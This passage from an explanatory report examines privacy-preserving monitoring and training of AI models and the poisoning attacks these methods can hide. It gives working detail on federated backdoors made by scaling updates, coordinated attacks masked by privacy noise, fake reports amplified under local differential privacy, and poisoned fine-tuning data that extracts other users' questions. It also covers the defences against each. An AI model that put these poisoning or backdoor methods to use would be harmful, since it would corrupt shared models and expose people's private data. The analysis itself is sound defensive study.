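Processing time rises steeply with model size. NEXUS, a homomorphic system, took about 37 seconds to process one input with BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. PUMA, a 2023 system that splits the work between three parties, took about five minutes per token with a model of 7 billion parameters. Even at 200 seconds for a one-word verdict, checking a million conversations a day would require about 2,300 such systems running continuously.

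A more practical method splits the work between a protected processor and an unprotected GPU. Protected processors run language models slowly, so *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) sends the heaviest multiplications to the GPU. The processor adds noise to the numbers before sending them, then removes its effect from the results. An attacker could reconstruct users' prompts from the numbers with almost 80 per cent accuracy when no noise was added, but learned no more than an unrelated prompt would reveal when it was.

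SpliTEE was nearly twice as fast as running the whole model on the protected processor. The tests used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, which would be large enough for a monitor but are much smaller than the company's main model. The design assumes the GPU's operator may spy on the numbers but will do the calculations honestly, so it doesn't protect against tampering.

A zero-knowledge proof could show an auditor that the company had run the approved monitor on the conversations without revealing their text. The company itself would still see the conversations, because it has to run the monitor before it can prove that it did. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) uses such proofs to let developers demonstrate a model's test results while keeping its weights secret.

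| Method | Can the operator read the text? | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected processor alone | Not if the hardware holds | 3 to 4 billion parameters | Almost twice SpliTEE's time |
| SpliTEE | Not if the hardware and the noise hold | 3 to 4 billion | About half the time of the protected processor alone |
| Homomorphic encryption (NEXUS) | No | About 110 million | About 37 seconds per input |
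| Multi-party computation (PUMA) | Not unless the parties collude | 7 billion | About 5 minutes per token |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLMPoT) | Yes, but the auditor can't | 13 billion | An estimated 131 seconds to prove a test score, after a long initial commitment |

The costs were measured on different tasks and machines, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. For now, a company that wants to monitor a million conversations a day without being able to see them has to rely on protected hardware.

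### Audits without seeing the data

The auditor who signs the support company's secret rules also needs to know whether the monitor works. OpenMined, a non-profit, builds software for such audits, in which outsiders ask questions about data or models they aren't allowed to see. Kendrea Beers and Helen Toner describe two cases in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

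Outside researchers studied the recommendation algorithms of LinkedIn and Dailymotion as part of the Christchurch Call, an initiative by governments and technology companies against terrorist content online. With OpenMined's software, a researcher writes an analysis using invented sample data. The company reviews the code and runs it on the real data, and the researcher receives only the approved result.

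This gives outsiders access they would rarely get otherwise, but the company sees every question in advance and can refuse to answer. The researcher also has to trust the company to use the real data, unless protected hardware runs the analysis.

The other case, with the UK's AI Security Institute, involved a test where both sides have secrets to protect. A government tester may not want a developer to see its questions about dangerous subjects, since the developer could train the model to pass. The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights. If both load their secrets into a protected area, the software there can run the test and release only the score. OpenMined showed that this can work using GPT-2, an old public model, so the trial produced no new information about a secret model.

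The support company's auditor could test the misuse monitor in the same way. The auditor would load 1,000 secret test conversations, half of them harmful, into the protected area and learn only how many harmful conversations the monitor caught and how many harmless ones it wrongly flagged. The company wouldn't see the tests, and the auditor wouldn't need any customer's text. Each run would reveal at most about 18 bits of information about the monitor's rules. But someone who could repeat the test indefinitely, changing one conversation each time, could gradually work out what the monitor misses, so the company should limit the number of runs.

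## When hiding individual data also hides tampering

Protected hardware still receives each customer's text. A company can avoid collecting the text by leaving it on customers' phones and collecting only results the phones compute from it. It can combine many people's results before anyone sees them, or have each phone add noise to its own result. Both methods make it harder for the company to spy on customers, but also harder to detect a customer who sends false results.

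### Three phones and their masks

Suppose the support company's app suggests words as customers type, and the company wants the suggestions to improve with use. In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's text and sends the server an update, a list of changes to the weights. The server averages the updates to improve the shared model. The text never leaves the phone, but an update can reveal some of it.

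Secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals the sum of many parties' contributions but no single contribution. For example, three customers named Maria, Ben and Carla each have a phone that sends an update to one model weight. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Maria and Ben share the mask 50, Maria and Carla share 20, and Ben and Carla share 70. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so −86 becomes 14.

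| Phone | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 2 | +50 and +20 | 72 |
| Ben | 3 | −50 and +70 | 23 |
| Carla | 4 | −20 and −70 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 109, which becomes 9 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the server gets the right total. A single message reveals nothing about the number it hides, because suitable masks could turn any number from 0 to 99 into 72.

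A real update has a mask for every weight. In SecAgg, a 2017 protocol that *DisAgg* (2026) calls the first practical one, each pair of phones agrees on a short secret and expands it into a long list of masks. If Carla's phone loses its signal, her masks no longer cancel. The phones therefore share pieces of their secrets in advance, so that enough of the remaining phones can help the server rebuild the missing masks. But if Carla's message is only late, the server could then unmask it. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that each phone adds another private mask to protect its update in that case.

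SecAgg less than doubles the data that phones send, according to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019). SecAgg works even if a third of the phones drop out, and it keeps updates private even if an attacker controls a third of the phones and sees everything on the server. But it pairs every phone with every other, which is a problem for large groups because 10,000 phones form about 50 million pairs. A later version, SecAgg+, pairs each phone with only a few others.

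### A false update inside the sum

SecAgg limits what malicious phones can learn, but not what they can send. If Carla submits 40 instead of 4, her masked message becomes 50, and the server receives 72, 23 and 50, which add up to 45 modulo 100.

The total of 45 may look too high, but the server can't tell who caused it. It would have received the same three messages if Maria had submitted 38, Ben 3 and Carla 4, with masks of 10, 24 and 30. Every other way of splitting 45 between the three customers also fits some set of masks. With thousands of phones, even the total might look normal.

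The server could test the combined model instead of the updates. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that the server may have no suitable test data, since federated learning is meant to leave the data with its owners. A backdoored model would also pass most ordinary tests.

### Federated backdoors since 2018

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single participant can plant a backdoor in the shared model. The attacker trains a backdoored model and multiplies the resulting update so that averaging doesn't dilute it. If the server averages 100 updates, for example, an attacker who wants to change a weight by 1 submits a change of 100. In the paper's image experiment, one attacker taking part in one round of training was enough for the backdoor to work every time.

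Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained a word predictor with 80,000 participants. An attacker who controlled 8 of them could make the model suggest a chosen word about half the time. An attacker who could alter only the training data, not the updates, needed 400 participants for the same result. The researchers noted that secure aggregation made their attack easier, because the server couldn't look for unusual updates or trace them to anyone.

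Those experiments are now old, and an attacker in a real system faces obstacles. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) notes that the server picks participants at random and that the attacker may not know how the server combines their updates. It's also often unclear how long a backdoor would last. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviewed nineteen studies of attacks by several participants working together, twelve of which didn't report what happened after the attackers stopped. In one that did, the backdoors still worked between 58 and 99.5 per cent of the time after 120 rounds of honest training, depending on the set of images.

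Lian and colleagues also found that most of the advantage of splitting a backdoor trigger among several attackers came from the number of attackers. Researchers commonly believed that a backdoor is stronger when each attacker plants a different piece of the trigger, but those who reported this had compared several attackers with one. In 875 training runs on image classifiers, adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setup. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally.

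Splitting the trigger makes testing harder. The models often responded to a single piece, so a defender who blocks only the complete trigger may leave pieces that still work.

### When privacy noise hides a bad update

If the server can see individual updates, it can look for ones that differ from the rest. This is harder when phones add noise to their updates to protect their owners' privacy. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences against backdoors in this setting. Adding the required noise often made attackers harder to spot than leaving it out, but it also weakened their backdoors.

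Attackers who coordinated could avoid this choice. Their attack succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time on average across four image and text datasets, compared with 57.5 per cent for attackers who obeyed the noise rule and 51.9 per cent for those who ignored it. When participants were chosen at random, the coordinated attack succeeded over 97 per cent of the time if a fifth of them were malicious, but less often and less reliably if only a twentieth were. Controlling a fifth of a popular app's users would be hard, but it might be easier in a project with ten participants.

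Li and colleagues found no remedy without serious drawbacks. When the server added strong noise of its own, the attack's success on handwritten digits fell from 99.9 to 42 per cent, but the model's accuracy fell from 88 to 11 per cent, barely better than guessing. Discarding updates at random also harmed the model more than it weakened the attack. A strict deadline could exclude attackers who need time to coordinate, but it would also exclude honest people with slow phones.

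### One fake "yes" can count as ten

Companies also use noise to collect simple statistics. Suppose the support company wants to know how many customers have missed a payment, without learning whether any particular customer has. Under local differential privacy, each customer's phone adds noise to its answer before sending it, so customers don't have to trust the company to add it.

The oldest method is randomised response. Each phone reports the true answer with probability p and the opposite with probability q, where:

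p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and q = 1 / (e^ε + 1)

At an epsilon of 0.1, a phone tells the truth only 52.5 per cent of the time, so a single "yes" reveals almost nothing. The company can still estimate the total. If T of n customers have missed a payment, it should expect this number of "yes" reports:

Y = pT + q(n − T) = qn + (p − q)T

Solving for T gives the company's estimate:

T ≈ (Y − qn) / (p − q)

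Dividing by p − q undoes the noise, but it also magnifies fake reports. Suppose an attacker adds one fake participant who always reports "yes". Both Y and n rise by 1, so the estimate rises by:

(1 − q) / (p − q) = p / (p − q) = e^ε / (e^ε − 1)

This is the most that one fake report can add, about 1.6 at an epsilon of 1 and 10.5 at an epsilon of 0.1. A participant who gives a false "yes" to untampered software adds only 1 on average, because the software sometimes flips the answer.

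The table shows the effect of 1,000 fake reports in a total of 100,000. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate due to privacy noise alone.

| Epsilon | Chance of a true report | What one fake "yes" adds | Shift from 1,000 fakes | Ordinary error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 1.05 | 1.1 percentage points | 0.07 points |
| 1 | 73% | 1.6 | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |
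| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.5 | 10.5 points | 3.2 points |

At an epsilon of 0.1, a true figure of 5 per cent would appear as about 15.5 per cent. The company couldn't identify the fakes from their reports, because nearly half of honest customers without a missed payment also report "yes".

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) showed that a better formula can't remove the weakness, which affects every usefully accurate local method in which each person sends a single message without further exchanges. The privacy guarantee makes each message almost independent of the person's true answer, so the company has to treat small changes in the messages as signs of large changes in the true answers.

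Questions with many possible answers are even more vulnerable. If the company asks which of d words a customer typed, attackers can distort the results roughly √d/ε times as much as they could by just lying about the word. With 10,000 words and an epsilon of 1, that is about 100 times as much, ignoring constants, so attackers controlling around 1 per cent of the phones could make the results worthless. Cheu, Smith and Ullman also found that equally accurate methods can differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation, so a company should compare their resistance before choosing one.

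### Detecting fake reports

Fake reports are easier to detect when each report contains more information. In some methods, a phone sends a long row of ones and zeros, with one digit for each possible answer. An attacker promoting several answers at once tends to set the same digits to one in every fake report, which leaves a pattern.

In *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns without knowing which answers the attacker was promoting. Against the best-known attack, their detector usually had an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with 0.3 for an earlier method. They also built a test for attackers who hide the pattern better. It doesn't identify the fake reports, but it correctly showed whether an attack was happening in nearly every setting they tried. A company that gets this warning can at least withhold the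 statistic.

Neither test can catch people who enter false answers and let the software add the noise as intended, because their reports look exactly like everyone else's. But these people give up the extra influence, so each can affect the result only as much as one false answer would.

### How differential privacy limits poison

The noise added by differentially private training can also work against an attacker, because it limits the influence of every record, including poisoned ones. One poisoned record can change the probability that training produces a certain kind of model by at most a factor of e^ε, so k poisoned records can change it by at most a factor of e^(kε). Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this reasoning to prove a limit on how far any poisoning attack can succeed.

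Suppose training on clean data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model that approves a certain fraudulent refund. The table shows how high that chance could rise with poisoned records when epsilon is 0.1.

| Poisoned records | Largest possible factor | Highest chance of a bad model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 | 15% |
| 250 | 72 billion | No useful limit |

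The guarantee is strong against ten records, weak against the contractor's fifty, and useless against the 250 used to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. At an epsilon of 1, even ten records could multiply the chance by up to 22,000. The small allowance for failure, δ, weakens the guarantee further.

An attack may still fail even when the proven limit on its damage is too loose to be useful. Ma and colleagues' attacks on simple models succeeded only with enough poisoned records, and did less damage than the theory allowed. But a company that wants the proven protection has to accept lower accuracy. In the federated tests by Li and colleagues, where every phone added its own noise, the models' accuracy collapsed at an epsilon of 0.5.

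The guarantee also depends on someone trustworthy adding the noise. The support company can do this when it fine-tunes its model on its own machines. In federated learning, an attacker who controls a phone can ignore the rules and control a whole update instead of a few records. The server can limit each phone's influence and add the noise itself, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this only partly stopped their attack and made the model less accurate.

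### Proving that a hidden number is allowed

Carla's false update of 40 would have failed if her phone had had to prove that its number was within an agreed range. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system that checks this without revealing the number.

Prio uses two or more servers, ideally run by different organisations. If Maria's answer is "yes", or 1, her phone might send 37 to one server and 64 to the other. These add up to 101, which counts as 1 because only the last two digits of any sum are kept, but either number alone looks random. If Ben's answer is "no", or 0, his phone might send 82 to the first server and 18 to the second. The first server's total is then 19 and the second's is 82, which add up to 1 under the same rule. The organisations running the servers learn that one person said "yes" but not who.

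Without a further check, Carla could submit 40 by sending 15 to one server and 25 to the other, and neither server could detect it. Prio therefore makes each phone prove that its number x satisfies a rule. For yes-or-no answers, the rule is x × (x − 1) = 0. Prio uses a large prime number in place of 100 so that only 0 and 1 satisfy this rule. The phone encodes the multiplication as polynomials to make a zero-knowledge proof, then splits the proof between the servers, which check it together.

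In a test with five servers around the world, Prio handled submissions 5.7 times more slowly than a system with no privacy protection. An older kind of zero-knowledge proof made the servers 267 times slower. A phone needed only 26 milliseconds to prepare its answers to 434 yes-or-no questions.

Prio keeps the answers private if at least one server is honest, but the result is reliable only if all of them are. The support company would have to find an outside partner, and a corrupt employee at either organisation could still falsify the total.

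Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh describe randomised response as robust because one phone can change the raw number of "yes" reports by at most 1, but a fake "yes" can count as 10.5 in the corrected estimate. Prio avoids this problem because its servers can add noise to the final total, so no correction is needed. With Prio, the 1,000 fakes would move the result by at most 1 percentage point, even at an epsilon of 0.1.

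A range check still accepts false values within the allowed range. A car can't report a speed of 100,000 kilometres an hour, but it can report 90 when it is doing 50. If the limit on a model update were 10, Carla could submit 10 instead of 4. The check prevents one phone from overwriting the model in a single round, but it doesn't stop many phones from each shifting the model slightly in the same direction.

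### Averaging that resists outliers

A server can also combine updates so that extreme ones have less influence. If Maria submits 2, Ben 3 and Carla 40, the average is 15 but the median is 3. Other methods discard updates that are far from the rest.

Methods like these usually require access to each update, so they don't work with ordinary secure aggregation. They can also reduce accuracy, because people's data differ and an honest customer who writes in an unusual language may look like an attacker. Some can even help the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum, a method that favours updates close to their neighbours, made their attack stronger. In some of Li and colleagues' 2026 tests, Krum and two newer defences kept a larger share of the malicious updates than of the honest ones.

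Many of these methods also need most of the chosen participants to be honest. *FAROS* (2026), a defence, states this as an assumption. If a fifth of all phones are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round, at least half of those ten will be malicious in about 3 per cent of rounds. Over 100 rounds, the attacker can expect about three such chances, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker needed only one round. Picking 100 phones each time makes such a round extremely unlikely.

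The company could compromise by using secure aggregation within groups of 20 phones and comparing the groups' totals. It could then reject a group with an unusual total without seeing anyone's update. But a total for 20 people reveals more about each person than a total for 10,000, and rejecting a group because of one attacker would also discard up to 19 honest contributions.

### Limiting fake accounts

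All these attacks get stronger as the attacker adds participants, so it helps to make each one expensive to add. The support company could accept reports only from customers who have bought something, and only one per order. At $40 a kettle, 1,000 fake reports would cost the attacker $40,000, unless the kettles could be returned for a refund.

The company must also limit how often each account can contribute. In one of Lian and colleagues' experiments, a single attacker who contributed four times did almost as well as four attackers.

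Checking that reports come from genuine customers takes away some of the privacy the system is meant to provide. Single-use credentials can reduce this loss by showing that a report comes from a genuine customer without identifying them. Strict checks may still exclude honest people, such as someone who received the kettle as a gift.

*CARVY-FL* (2026) distinguishes fake participants from real ones that an attacker has taken over. Limits on accounts work against fake participants but not against malware on the phones of 1,000 real customers, each with a genuine order.

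### Moving the checks into protected hardware

Cheu, Smith and Ullman suggest using attestation to ensure that each phone adds its noise correctly. An attacker could still type a false answer, but the approved software would randomise it, so 1,000 false answers at an epsilon of 0.1 would move the estimate by about 1 percentage point instead of 10.5. However, an attacker who owns the phone can spend weeks trying to break its protection. Customers with older phones may also be unable to take part.

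The company could instead run the check on its server. Phones would encrypt their updates for a protected area of the server, where approved software would inspect each one, discard suspicious ones and release only the average. This would restore the detection that secure aggregation prevents, without showing individual updates to staff. It needs extra computing, and customers have to trust the hardware's maker. The coordinated attack that Li and colleagues tested could also get past the software in the protected area, because it works even when a defence has access to every update.

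### Poison that extracts other people's data

Poisoned training data can also make a model reveal what other people contributed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) studied companies that fine-tune a model on examples submitted by users. The attacker submitted examples that taught the model to produce questions on a requested topic. After the company released the model, the attacker asked it for questions on many topics, hoping to recover questions that other users had submitted.

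The training data contained 5,040 honest examples. Without poisoned examples, the attacker could recover 2.38 per cent of the other users' mathematics questions (roughly 120) almost word for word from a model with 14 billion parameters. Adding 50 poisoned examples raised this to 8.84 per cent (roughly 445). For a different model, trained on a mixture of mathematics and programming, the rate rose from 1.90 to 5.85 per cent. The attacker never saw the weights and didn't need to know which base model the company had used.

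The support company's customers can't submit finished examples, but the company trains on their conversations. When the attacker could only chat with a model and let it write the replies, the attack was weaker and recovered 3.49 per cent of the mathematics questions from the 14-billion-parameter model. These tests didn't use customer support conversations, so they don't show how often the method would recover a message like Maria's.

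Filtering the training data did little to stop the attack. Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with the honest ones and tried to find them with three programs that look for unusual text and an AI judge. The best result came from a program that examined only the answers, which found 39 per cent of the poisoned examples, but 63 per cent of its flags were wrong (an F1 score of 0.378). The AI judge found 4 per cent. Half of the ten setups found none, because the poisoned examples were ordinary, correct-looking questions and answers.

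The company can also limit repeated requests from one account. This would slow the attack, because the attacker in the main experiments collected about 40,000 answers. Another defence is to train the model to predict only its own replies and not the customers' messages. This reduced word-for-word leaks in the experiments, though poisoning still increased them in most cases.

Training with differential privacy would limit what the model could reveal about Maria's conversation even if nobody noticed the poisoned records, because the guarantee holds no matter which records the attacker has added. But the noise added in training might make the model worse at answering questions about kettles.
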